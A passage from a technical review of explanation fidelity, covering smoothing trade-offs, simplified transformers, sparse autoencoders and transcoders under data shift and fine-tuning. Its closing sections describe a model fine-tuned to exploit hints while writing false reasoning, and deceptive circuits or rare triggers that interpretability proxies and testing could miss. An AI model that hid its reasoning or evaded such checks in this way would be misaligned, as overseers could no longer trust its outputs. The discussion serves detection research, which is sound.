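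Lower infidelity did not always help people either. In one experiment, each image showed an animal in one half and a caption in the other, and 16 people used explanations to guess which half the network relied on. Smoothing the gradient reduced its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised the share of correct guesses only from 47% to 50%, the rate expected by chance. With the explanation that minimized infidelity, 88% of guesses were correct.

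#### When the theory guarantees an improvement

Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed explanation is at most as sensitive as the original explanations are on average in the surrounding area. A further theorem bounds its infidelity by the average infidelity of the originals, multiplied by

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to a change $I$ varies little across the smoothing window compared with the size of the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is small if those errors cancel when averaged. Smoothing is certain to reduce the average infidelity if this factor is below 1. For example, if $C_1 = 0.04$, $C_2$ has to be below 0.6.

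The paper states that the theorem holds for $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but above 0.25 the denominator is negative and the bound is meaningless. Using the triangle inequality fixes this by changing the denominator to $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, which makes the bound valid for any $C_1$ below 1 and slightly tighter.

### What excess sensitivity implies

An explanation that changes much more than the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. Yeh and colleagues express this with robust infidelity, the largest infidelity at any input within a distance $r$ of $x$. Let $A(x)$ be the largest average change in the explanation's predicted effect, $I^\top E$, when the input moves by at most $r$. Let $B(x)$ and $B(x - I)$ be the largest average changes in the model's output under the same moves, before and after subtracting $I$. Then

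$$\max_{\|u\| \leq r} \text{INFD}(x+u) \;\geq\; \left(\frac{A(x) - B(x) - B(x-I)}{2}\right)^2$$

The proof compares the explanation's errors at two neighbouring inputs. If the explanation's prediction changes by $A$ while the outputs it should predict barely change, the two errors differ by nearly $A$, so at least one of them is nearly $A/2$ or more.

For example, one applicant's explanation implies that earning 10,000 more would lower her probability of default by 0.05. Her neighbour's explanation implies a reduction of 0.35. An auditor finds that the model's outputs for the two differ by at most 0.02, both at their current incomes and with the extra 10,000. At least one explanation must be wrong by $(0.30 - 0.02 - 0.02)/2 = 0.13$ or more.

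The theorem applies to any explanation method and doesn't require a smooth model. But it holds only if $A(x)$ is at least the sum of the two $B$ terms, a condition the paper omits. Without that condition, a linear model explained by its own coefficients would be a counterexample. Its $A(x)$ and infidelity are both zero, but squaring the negative difference between $A(x)$ and the $B$ terms gives a positive lower bound.

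Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee fidelity, because the bound is zero or close to it when $A$ is small. High max-sensitivity doesn't imply that $A$ is large, either. Yeh and colleagues prove only that $A$ can't exceed max-sensitivity times the average size of $I$, although they treat max-sensitivity as an approximation to $A$. For example, if income and debt always change by the same amount, explanations with coefficients of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) predict the same effects, so $A$ is zero even though max-sensitivity may be large.

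### Free for some models, costly for others

Tan and Tian (2023) state the trade-off most directly in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model's explanations are stable with no loss of faithfulness. For other models, they show that smoothing the model with a kernel can make explanations more robust, but argue that it may also make them less faithful. They prove this for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures. They present the trade-off as new, although *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already described one for saliency maps.

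These results seem to contradict those of Yeh and colleagues because the two papers measure fidelity differently. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that Tan and Tian's metric amounts to matching the gradient when one perturbs the input with normally distributed noise and uses ordinary distance. The exact gradient is perfect by that standard, so smoothing cannot improve it. Yeh and colleagues' standard uses larger changes, for which the exact gradient may be a poor explanation, so smoothing may improve it. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) also uses the plain gradient as its reference and finds that stronger smoothing lowers fidelity but makes explanations more stable when the network is retrained with different random choices.

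*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes SmoothGrad as creating a surrogate. This is literally true because the average of a model's gradients is the exact gradient of the averaged model. For $|x|$, the averaged model replaces the sharp corner with the curve $(x^2 + h^2)/(2h)$, which is at most $h/2$ above the original. The smoothed explanation is exact for this rounded model but misleading about the original to the extent that the two differ.

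The "free" explanations in Tan and Tian's title require a robust model. Yeh and colleagues made their digit network robust by training it to resist attacks. Its gradients had an infidelity of 0.36, compared with 2.42 for an ordinary network. Their sensitivity was 0.21, while the paper gives two values for the ordinary network, 0.56 and 2.32. Limiting a model's curvature limits both the sensitivity and the infidelity of its gradients, which explains why the two can fall together. However, infidelity is not scaled by how much the model's output varies, so a network with a flatter output would score better even if its explanations were no more informative. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* finds that training a model to resist attacks makes its explanations more stable on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

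### Should similar inputs have similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations should be stable under small changes to the input, because an explanation is valid around an input only if it stays roughly the same nearby, and because a stable surrogate can stand in for the model in a small neighbourhood. The second reason holds only if the surrogate is also faithful, since an explanation that is the same for every input is stable but can't replace the model.

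*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness can help achieve fidelity. On its account, when several interpretations fit the same behaviour, robust ones should help identify the model's actual reasoning, and some insights should hold across all of them. This may help to discard explanations that depend on arbitrary details of the method. But robust explanations can also agree because they share a flaw, such as heavy smoothing that blurs the same detail in all of them.

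The evidence on whether stabilizing an explanation makes it more faithful also depends on the metric. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) proposes MeTFA, a method for stabilizing feature attributions. MeTFA made some explanations slightly less faithful on traditional metrics but significantly more faithful on new "robust" metrics. The paper suggests that the original explanations may have scored well on the traditional metrics by overfitting to fragile features. But if the model uses those features, a faithful explanation should include them.

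This is the main reason to require stability only where the model behaves similarly. Subhash and colleagues note that an explanation's robustness depends partly on the model's curvature, but that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model does. Only this extra change is a fault of the method. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test that Wiegreffe and colleagues designed for models that produce both a label and a written explanation. The tester adds increasing noise to the input and checks whether the labels and explanations become unstable at the same noise levels. Passing this test is necessary for fidelity but doesn't establish it.

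However, similar outputs aren't enough to show that a model behaves similarly. Suppose the bank's model computes two risk scores and uses the higher one. One applicant scores 0.61 and 0.60, and her neighbour scores 0.60 and 0.61. Both get an output of 0.61, but a small reduction in the first score helps only the first applicant. An explanation that gave both the same advice would be stable but wrong. A large reduction in either score has nearly the same effect for both applicants, because the other score soon becomes the higher one. Whether the explanations should differ therefore depends on the size of the change the applicant is considering.

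Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also qualify their position for models that aren't robust. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and suggest that someone debugging it probably needs to see the noisy pixels in the explanation. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs only the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. An auditor's needs are closer to the debugger's. She needs to know if a trivial change in an application can reverse the bank's decision, and a smoothed explanation would hide this.

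### Choosing the balance explicitly

If different readers need different explanations, one can let them choose. Tadesse and colleagues propose a method called POE that minimizes a weighted sum of losses. With only fidelity and robustness, the objective is

$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|E(x_n) - \nabla f(x_n)\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,m} s(x_n, x_m)\,\|E(x_n) - E(x_m)\|^2$$

where $\nabla f$ is the model's gradient and $s$ gives more weight to pairs of similar inputs. For two inputs on either side of zero in the $|x|$ example, with $s = 1$ for the pair, the gradients are −1 and 1. If $\lambda_F = 0.8$ and $\lambda_R = 0.2$, the best explanations are −0.5 and 0.5. If $\lambda_R$ is zero, they are the exact gradients, and as $\lambda_F$ approaches zero, both approach zero. When all the inputs are known in advance, a computer can solve this as a standard quadratic problem. To explain new inputs as they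 arrive, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a method for estimating a smooth function from a limited number of observations.

They compare POE with SmoothGrad and LIME, which are usually adjusted by changing the width of the neighbourhood. Widening it doesn't always make explanations more stable. On a cubic function, SmoothGrad became less faithful without becoming more robust. Averaging the slope of $x^3$ over normal noise with standard deviation $\delta$ gives $3x^2 + 3\delta^2$, so every explanation is too high by the same amount and the differences between them remain. On an exponential function, both fidelity and robustness could get worse. For $e^x$, averaging multiplies every slope by $e^{\delta^2/2}$, so with $\delta = 1$ the explanations and the differences between them all become 65% larger.

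These experiments define robustness broadly. Tadesse and colleagues set $s = 1$ for every pair of inputs, so explanations count as unstable if they differ even between opposite ends of the input range. The optimal solution then moves every gradient the same fraction of the way towards the overall average. This tests how well a method can approach a single global explanation, not how it responds to small changes. The later experiments on photographs do use a similarity that declines with distance.

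The comparison with LIME may also be unfair. The paper's formula for LIME has no constant term, so the fitted surrogate always predicts zero when all the features are zero. If the experiments used this formula, the surrogate often can't match the gradient even in a very small neighbourhood. For $e^x$ at $x = 2$, its slope would approach $e^2/2 \approx 3.7$, while the true slope is $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

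The right balance may depend on how the explanation will be used. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, but predicted the effects of hypothetical changes better with robust explanations. For detecting bias, they cite a study that favours smoothness, meaning that similar features within one explanation, such as neighbouring pixels, have similar scores. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she earned more may therefore need a different explanation from an auditor examining the same refusal.

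The weights are hard to interpret. Multiplying the model's output by 10 multiplies both losses by 100 and leaves their balance unchanged, but adding more inputs adds many more pairs, so the same $\lambda_R$ then enforces more stability. An analyst who uses LIME can show the trade-off between fidelity and stability without POE by fitting surrogates at several neighbourhood widths, with the same random seed for neighbouring inputs, and reporting fidelity and sensitivity for each width. She should measure fidelity on the same set of changes at every width, for example income increases of up to 10,000, so that the results are comparable.

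## Simplified versions of neural networks on new data and after fine-tuning

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network through its internal computations, so in principle it can distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input. In Anthropic's approach (Anthropic, 2025), researchers first look for features, the interpretable building blocks of a network's computations, and then describe circuits, the processes by which features interact. A whole network is too complicated to read directly, so they usually simplify part of it and study the simplified network. This simplified network is also a surrogate, and it can lose fidelity on new data or after the original network is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task.

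### Ways to simplify a network

Most of the networks below are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer divides text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps a list of numbers, the activations, for each position. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP layers then process each position separately. In an attention head, position $i$ has a query $q_i$, every position $j$ up to $i$ has a key $k_j$, and the share of attention that $i$ gives to $j$ is

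$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

One way to simplify an attention head is to project its keys and queries onto the few directions in which they vary most, found by singular value decomposition (SVD). Another is to cluster them and replace each with the centre of its cluster. Both methods need a sample of inputs. A third method, one-hot attention, gives all the attention to the highest-scoring key, so it needs no sample.

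A sparse autoencoder simplifies activations by rewriting them in terms of a large dictionary of features. For activations $h$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while keeping few features active, in the hope that each feature will have a readable meaning. A transcoder, the tool that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses to analyse MLP layers, has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input. It therefore imitates a computation, whereas an autoencoder only copies a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. A network with transcoders in place of its MLP layers is a replacement model.

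### Balanced brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified networks on a task with a known solution. They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so the preceding brackets determine its type. They scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket.

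Each network had two layers with one attention head each, 32-dimensional activations and 200,000 training sentences. The test sets had 20,000 sentences each.

| Test set | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Other bracket types in a familiar pattern of opening and closing | 100% |
| Unseen structure | The pattern itself | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% |

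The networks appeared to calculate how deeply nested each position was in the first layer, then attend to the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth in the second. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries, using directions and clusters computed from 1,000 training sequences. They then compared the simplified and original networks' attention patterns using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if the patterns are identical, and their predicted brackets using label fidelity.

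With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network matched almost all of the original's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly perfect. Clustering produced similar gaps. An analyst who studied only the simplified network would underestimate how well the original generalizes.

However, the seen structures are an unusually easy test. There are 42 balanced patterns of 10 brackets but about 2.7 million of 28 brackets, so long patterns rarely recur, and the longest sentence in the seen-structure set has only 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sentences from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with unseen structures. The four-dimensional network therefore also failed on ordinary new data,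 and testing on a random held-out sample would have revealed the problem without any shift in distribution.

On the test of greater depth, which does involve a shift, an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. When the original made mistakes at shallower depths, both versions tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. This is because a bracket and its partner always enclose an even number of positions, so the network also encodes whether a depth is odd or even. The projection kept this strong signal but blurred finer differences between depths. At depths above 10, the two versions made different errors, so the simplified network could explain some of the original's mistakes on familiar inputs but not those on unfamiliar ones.

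Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible causes. First, the training sequences contain no depths above 10, so the SVD may drop directions that matter only at greater depths. Adding deeper examples to the sample could fix this. Second, the SVD ranks directions by variance, not importance, so it can drop a weak feature even if the sample contains it. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, the first accounts for 99% of their combined variance ($100/101$), even if the network relies on the second to get rare cases right.

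One-hot attention doesn't depend on a sample, and it matched the original network on both seen and unseen structures. At greater nesting depths, however, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which often gave the correct bracket the most attention but gave too much to others. For example, if the original gives 0.4 to the correct round bracket and 0.3 to each of two square brackets, the square brackets get 0.6 in total, and the network may predict a square one. One-hot attention gives everything to the round bracket and gets the answer right. An analyst who relied on it would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting, and testing on new structures would not have revealed the problem.

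#### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The test data included Java functions with deeper nesting and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and measured label fidelity on the characters that the original model predicted correctly.

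Fidelity was consistently lower in the unseen languages than in Java, and the difference was statistically significant. Deeper nesting in Java had no visible effect, possibly because the surrounding code also helps predict which bracket comes next. The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and keywords. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered fidelity on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. The full network copies better in new languages than one would expect from the simplified head.

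Like BCX, this test covers only correct predictions, so it leaves out the original model's mistakes, which are probably more common in unfamiliar languages. Friedman and colleagues note that they simplified only one component at a time in small models, and that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

### Sparse dictionaries on new data

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of the network's performance that survives when $\hat{h}$ replaces $h$:

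$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\hat{h}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $L$ is the network's prediction error when the activations are deleted, replaced by $\hat{h}$ or left unchanged. Deleting the activations raises the error so much that high scores are easy to get. If deletion raises the error from 3 to 10, an autoencoder that raises it to 3.07 scores 99%. The measure also uses the true next token, so it can miss changes in the network's predictions that leave the average error the same.

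*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains autoencoders for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma models on different datasets, then tests each autoencoder on its own dataset and the others, comparing the variance explained, the squared error and the change in the network's loss. This design is suitable for measuring the effect of new data because it distinguishes an autoencoder that fits poorly everywhere from one that fits only the data it was trained on.

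Results elsewhere are mixed. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) finds that TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ strongest features, reconstruct activations well on shifted data. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' features also did better on such data than those built on the original activations, except for one network, a ResNet. In language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) finds that logistic regression on the raw activations generalized better than classifiers that used an autoencoder's features. The classifiers were trained to detect properties of text and then tested on eight shifted datasets with 300 examples each. Some of these datasets changed the language, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

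These comparisons measure accuracy, which can rise while fidelity falls, as it did for one-hot attention. An autoencoder whose features classify better than the activations may have removed noise that still affects the network. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also warns that a feature that stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs produces few false alarms but may miss many examples of its concept. Even on familiar data from Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, the best combinations of autoencoder features detected concepts with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.897, compared with about 0.998 for a classifier trained directly on the activations. The two methods had different amounts of supervision, so the autoencoder may account for only part of the gap.

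New combinations of familiar concepts are a harder test. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses artificial data in which, for example, concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. When there were more concepts than dimensions, autoencoders failed to recover the underlying concepts, but sparse coding, which solves a separate fitting problem for each input, succeeded. With more concepts than dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap, so an encoder adapted to familiar pairs may misidentify the concepts in a new pair.

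A feature's meaning can also depend on the sample used to find it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a 2024 study of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. A refusal feature found in chat-formatted text did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text. Larger samples of the same kind may not help much. In one configuration in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing an autoencoder's training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the share of loss recovered from 99.5% to 99.7%. Similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features, according to the paper's subtitle. Similarly, the fidelity of approximation trees levelled off long before their rules stopped changing.

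#### Using poor reconstruction as a warning

If an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, its error can signal that an input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats the autoencoder as a surrogate for a language model and flags an input if the error is large or the reconstruction requires many features. The method works before the model begins its response and requires no labels.

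*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar check to decide whether to steer an image model, which means adjusting its activations along autoencoder features. It fits one autoencoder to three image collections, applies it to several datasets and measures the fraction of variance unexplained, $1 - R^2$. If this value is too high, the method uses the original model without steering.

The alarm detects only failures that increase the reconstruction error. As with the two correlated features, two dictionaries can reconstruct all the available data equally well but indicate different concepts. An input that separates the two concepts might still have a low error under the wrong dictionary.

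### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

A decision tree fitted to the bank's old model doesn't change when the bank retrains that model, so the triangle inequality limits how much fidelity the tree can lose. An autoencoder trained on the old network takes the new network's activations as input, so its output changes too. It can therefore remain accurate if fine-tuning only changes how strongly the features in its dictionary are active, but its error grows if fine-tuning moves the activations in directions the dictionary doesn't contain.

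*DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream-7B, a language model that fills in many positions of a text gradually instead of writing from left to right. It fits autoencoders to the base model and to a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, then inserts both sets into the fine-tuned version. The two sets gave nearly identical results at every layer tested except the deepest, layer 27, where they affected the model's loss differently. An analyst could therefore reuse the base model's autoencoders for most layers but would need to check them on the last layers.

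This can also fail when the network changes too much. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, saved at different stages of its original training. An autoencoder fitted to the final version of the matrix that turns activations into predictions failed on early versions. Separate autoencoders for each of 32 versions were accurate, but they needed many more active features and had no shared list of features for comparing the versions. A dictionary fitted to all the versions together solved both problems, but it needed a separate encoder and decoder for each version.

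#### Restored fidelity, changed features

The most informative study of adaptation, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), trains language models on text written by earlier generations of the same model, which gradually degrades them. It then applies the original autoencoders, either unchanged or after further training on the new activations. For Pythia-160M, adapting the autoencoder largely restored its reconstruction quality. But classifiers limited to the few most informative features became less accurate with each generation, most of all those limited to one feature, and adaptation did not fully reverse this decline.

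An adapted dictionary can therefore pass a fidelity test even though information once held by a single feature has spread over several. An analyst who kept the old feature's label, such as "mentions a court case", would be relying on a description that no longer fits well. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the damage to unadapted autoencoders depended strongly on the layer. Activations shifted more in later layers, but adapted autoencoders could still reconstruct them with few features.

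This complicates using an old autoencoder to measure how a network has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and analyzes the resulting models with autoencoders made for the original model. It argues that any change in the features must reflect a change in the network, since the autoencoder stays fixed. That is correct, but the network can also change in ways the features don't show. A change outside the dictionary's directions can leave the features the same, and a feature that is equally active before and after fine-tuning may play a different role in the new network. Reporting the reconstruction error for both the original and fine-tuned models would reveal at least some of these changes.

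In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar avoid part of this problem by using the mismatch as evidence. They fine-tuned the same Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible but false reasoning. The fine-tuned model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint. They then used cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model as anomaly detectors. An auditor can infer from an unusual reading that something has changed, even if the old dictionary has no feature that describes the new behaviour.

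Another remedy is to fit one autoencoder to both versions of the model. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) does this for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On the tuned version, the shared autoencoder explained 76.3% of the variance at layer 27, compared with 76.0% for an autoencoder fitted to that version alone. At layer 31, the figures were 82.7% and 81.5%. The shared autoencoder's normalized error at layer 31 was slightly higher (0.157 against 0.154), so the two performed about equally well. Sharing an autoencoder makes features directly comparable between versions, but it requires access to both in advance, and the autoencoder may not fit a third.

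### Replacing whole layers

An autoencoder changes one point in the network, while a replacement model can swap out every MLP layer at once, so errors from early layers affect the inputs of later ones. If each of 12 layers adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5% of the signal, the total error has a standard deviation of about 17% ($\sqrt{12} \times 5\%$), even if no layer amplifies the errors it receives. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed nearly as well as before when transcoders replaced only late layers, but worse when they replaced all layers at all positions in the image.

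*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three ways to test a surrogate model built from transcoders: replace one layer at a time, replace all layers but give each the original network's clean activations, or replace all layers and let the errors accumulate. An exact copy of every layer would score about the same in all three tests. Transcoders that do well only on clean activations have learned what each layer does on the original network's activations, but not on slightly different ones. The accumulated errors are therefore a distribution shift caused by the surrogate itself. Training the transcoders with accumulating errors could help, but they may then learn to correct one another's errors, which the original layers never had to do.

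Similar scores in all three tests don't show that the replacement works the same way as the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one such failure in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, and its behaviour still matched the toy model's.

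The bank example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's first layer combines high debt $d$ and a missed payment $m$ into a "high risk" signal, and its second layer refuses the application if the risk is high and the loan is large ($l$). All these quantities are 0 or 1. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature,

$$\max(0,\; d + m + l - 2)$$

which is 1 only if all three conditions hold. This feature can write the "high risk" signal into the first layer's output and the refusal into the second's. (Another feature handles risky applicants who want small loans.) A step-by-step version needs two active features for the same applicant, so training that rewards sparsity favours the shortcut. The transcoder is right about every applicant, but its circuit doesn't show that the refusal depends on the risk signal.

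### Explaining a large language model through a smaller one

Another obstacle for surrogates of commercial language models is the cost of queries. A LIME explanation can take 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would cost over \$100. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead run LIME or SHAP on a small model and use the result to explain the large one. They measure fidelity as the share of altered texts on which the explanation's prediction matches the large model's.

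Because the two models may differ, the method first tests a sample of inputs on which they agree. For each input $x_i$, it computes

$$d_i = q_{\text{small}}(x_i) - 0.9\, q_{\text{large}}(x_i)$$

where $q_{\text{small}}$ and $q_{\text{large}}$ are the fidelities, both measured against the large model, of explanations obtained from the small and the large model. It adds inputs until a 99% confidence interval for the average $d_i$ lies entirely above or below zero, or until it has used 50. If the small model passes, it supplies the explanations for every later input on which the two models give the same answer. For the rest, the method queries the large model.

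Liu and colleagues tested this with 12 models on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short written answers. They report fidelity of over 90% and costs 88.2% lower. Of the small models that passed the test, 98.9% did so correctly. For GPT-4o, the cheapest small models saved between 82% on multiple-choice questions and 93% on sentiment. Checking the interval after every input gives a bad model many chances to pass, so the true confidence is below 99%, but this seems to have done little harm here.

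The 90% is relative to the large model's own explanations. If those match the model on 80% of altered texts, a borrowed explanation needs to match it on only 72% to reach that figure. An explanation that always predicted the original answer might do as well, so the 90% is hard to interpret without that baseline.

The practical tests have a baseline. In one test, Liu and colleagues removed the least important examples from GPT-4o's prompts as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. The averages over eight tasks are as follows.

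| How examples were chosen | Share of examples removed |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.9% |
| Explanations from a small model | 55.4% |
| Explanations from GPT-4o | 60.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe the small model's explanations as reaching 91.7% of GPT-4o's performance. By the same calculation, random deletion reaches 76%, so the small model's explanations captured about 65% of GPT-4o's improvement over random deletion. They did better at finding examples that an attacker had added to mislead GPT-4o. After removal of the suspicious examples from a sentiment task, accuracy was 94.0% with the small model's explanations, 94.2% with GPT-4o's own and 87.1% with random deletion.

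The test of the small model covers only one task and one version of the large model, so an analyst would have to repeat it if either changed. Agreement on a single answer is weak evidence about later inputs, because *Surrogate Fidelity* found that models with similar predictions often relied on different parts of the input. Liu and colleagues expect the match to weaken on tasks that need complex reasoning. Their method then queries the large model more often, which saves less money, but it can't detect when both models reach the same answer for different reasons.

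### Explanations as statistical estimates

Many AI interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The researchers had used the standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the large number of statistical tests. The paper argues that AI interpretability has a similar but deeper problem.

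The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate model estimated from data. The surrogate answers queries about the network, such as "What would the output be if someone set this activation to zero?" An analyst has to choose a distribution of queries $\mu$, a class of permitted explanations $\mathcal{E}$ and a measure of error $D$. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

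$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. If every query is about the network's label on an ordinary input and $D$ counts mismatches, the risk is one minus label fidelity. The system $\mathfrak{C}$ consists of the network and a distribution of inputs, so new data or fine-tuning creates a new system. A low risk on the old system does not guarantee a low risk on the new one.

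The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that don't matter. Bracket sequences with seen structures don't make it identifiable, because the four-dimensional network and one-hot attention both answer almost perfectly. Queries about unseen structures distinguish the two. If some explanation answers every query exactly, removing queries can't make an unidentifiable task identifiable, because every explanation that was right before is still right.

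*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of ambiguity with different remedies. If the class of explanations is so flexible that many fit, restricting it can help. If the network has several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, the analyst needs more targeted interventions. For instance, switching off one mechanism may change nothing because another takes over, so the analyst would have to switch off both to see that either matters.

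To rule out dead salmons, the paper recommends a statistical version of the parameter-randomisation test, in which the analyst repeats the analysis on networks with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 random ones, the p-value is $1/21$, or just under 0.05. Passing is only weak evidence of fidelity, and partly trained networks are a stricter comparison. The framework doesn't stop analysts from choosing queries that favour their preferred explanation, although it asks them to report the choice.

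#### Are robust interpretations faithful?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* claims that robust interpretations tend to be faithful. Its example is a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would indicate bias, or simply "male". Sentences about female doctors and male nurses can show which interpretation still holds.

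Here, a robustness test does lead to the faithful interpretation, because the new sentences distinguish the two candidates. One-hot attention also held up on new bracket structures, but it misdescribed the network at greater depth. The bank's one-step circuit gives the right result for every possible applicant but leaves out a step. Robustness is therefore evidence of fidelity only to the extent that a rival explanation would have failed the same tests. The paper assesses whether four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none currently meets all three standards.

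### When a proxy contains no deception circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, points out that a replacement model can produce similar outputs to the original network through different mechanisms. It calls this the proxy fidelity problem. Suppose researchers search a replacement model for a deception circuit, a mechanism that makes the network mislead its users, and find none. The review argues that they can conclude only that they found no such circuit in the replacement model, because the original network may compute the same outputs in another way.

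*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) finds no circuits for extracting information in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper rules out a poor replacement model as the reason, because the replacement chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. But matching tokens can't rule this out, because the original may produce them with a circuit that the replacement bypasses.

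Even agreement on outputs is hard to establish for rare behaviour. If a network deceives its users on one input in 10,000, a proxy that never deceives anyone can have a fidelity of 99.99%. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.03% ($3/n$ for $n$ inputs). If the behaviour depends on a trigger that never occurs in the test distribution, testing more inputs from that distribution will not reveal it.

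Barez and colleagues recommend interchange interventions, which test internal steps as well as outputs. In the bank example, the tester runs the network on a risky applicant who wants a large loan, but replaces the "high risk" signal with its value from a safe applicant's run. The original network now approves the loan, but the one-step circuit still refuses it because it computes the refusal directly from debt, missed payment and loan size. Researchers can measure fidelity under intervention as the share of swaps after which the original and the proxy agree, and can train proxies to increase it.

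A high score on this test doesn't prove that the explanation is correct either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that two incompatible explanations can both score well. The tester also has to choose which activations in the original correspond to which features in the proxy, and a flexible enough mapping can produce a high score even if the network doesn't work as described. Testing for a deception circuit would require inputs that activate it, which researchers are least likely to have.

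Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a theoretical limit on how much a proxy's internal computations can differ from the original model's if it reconstructs the original to a given accuracy. This will be difficult, because the one-step circuit reproduces the output of both layers exactly for every applicant even though its mechanism is wrong. A useful limit would therefore need assumptions about more than reconstruction error.
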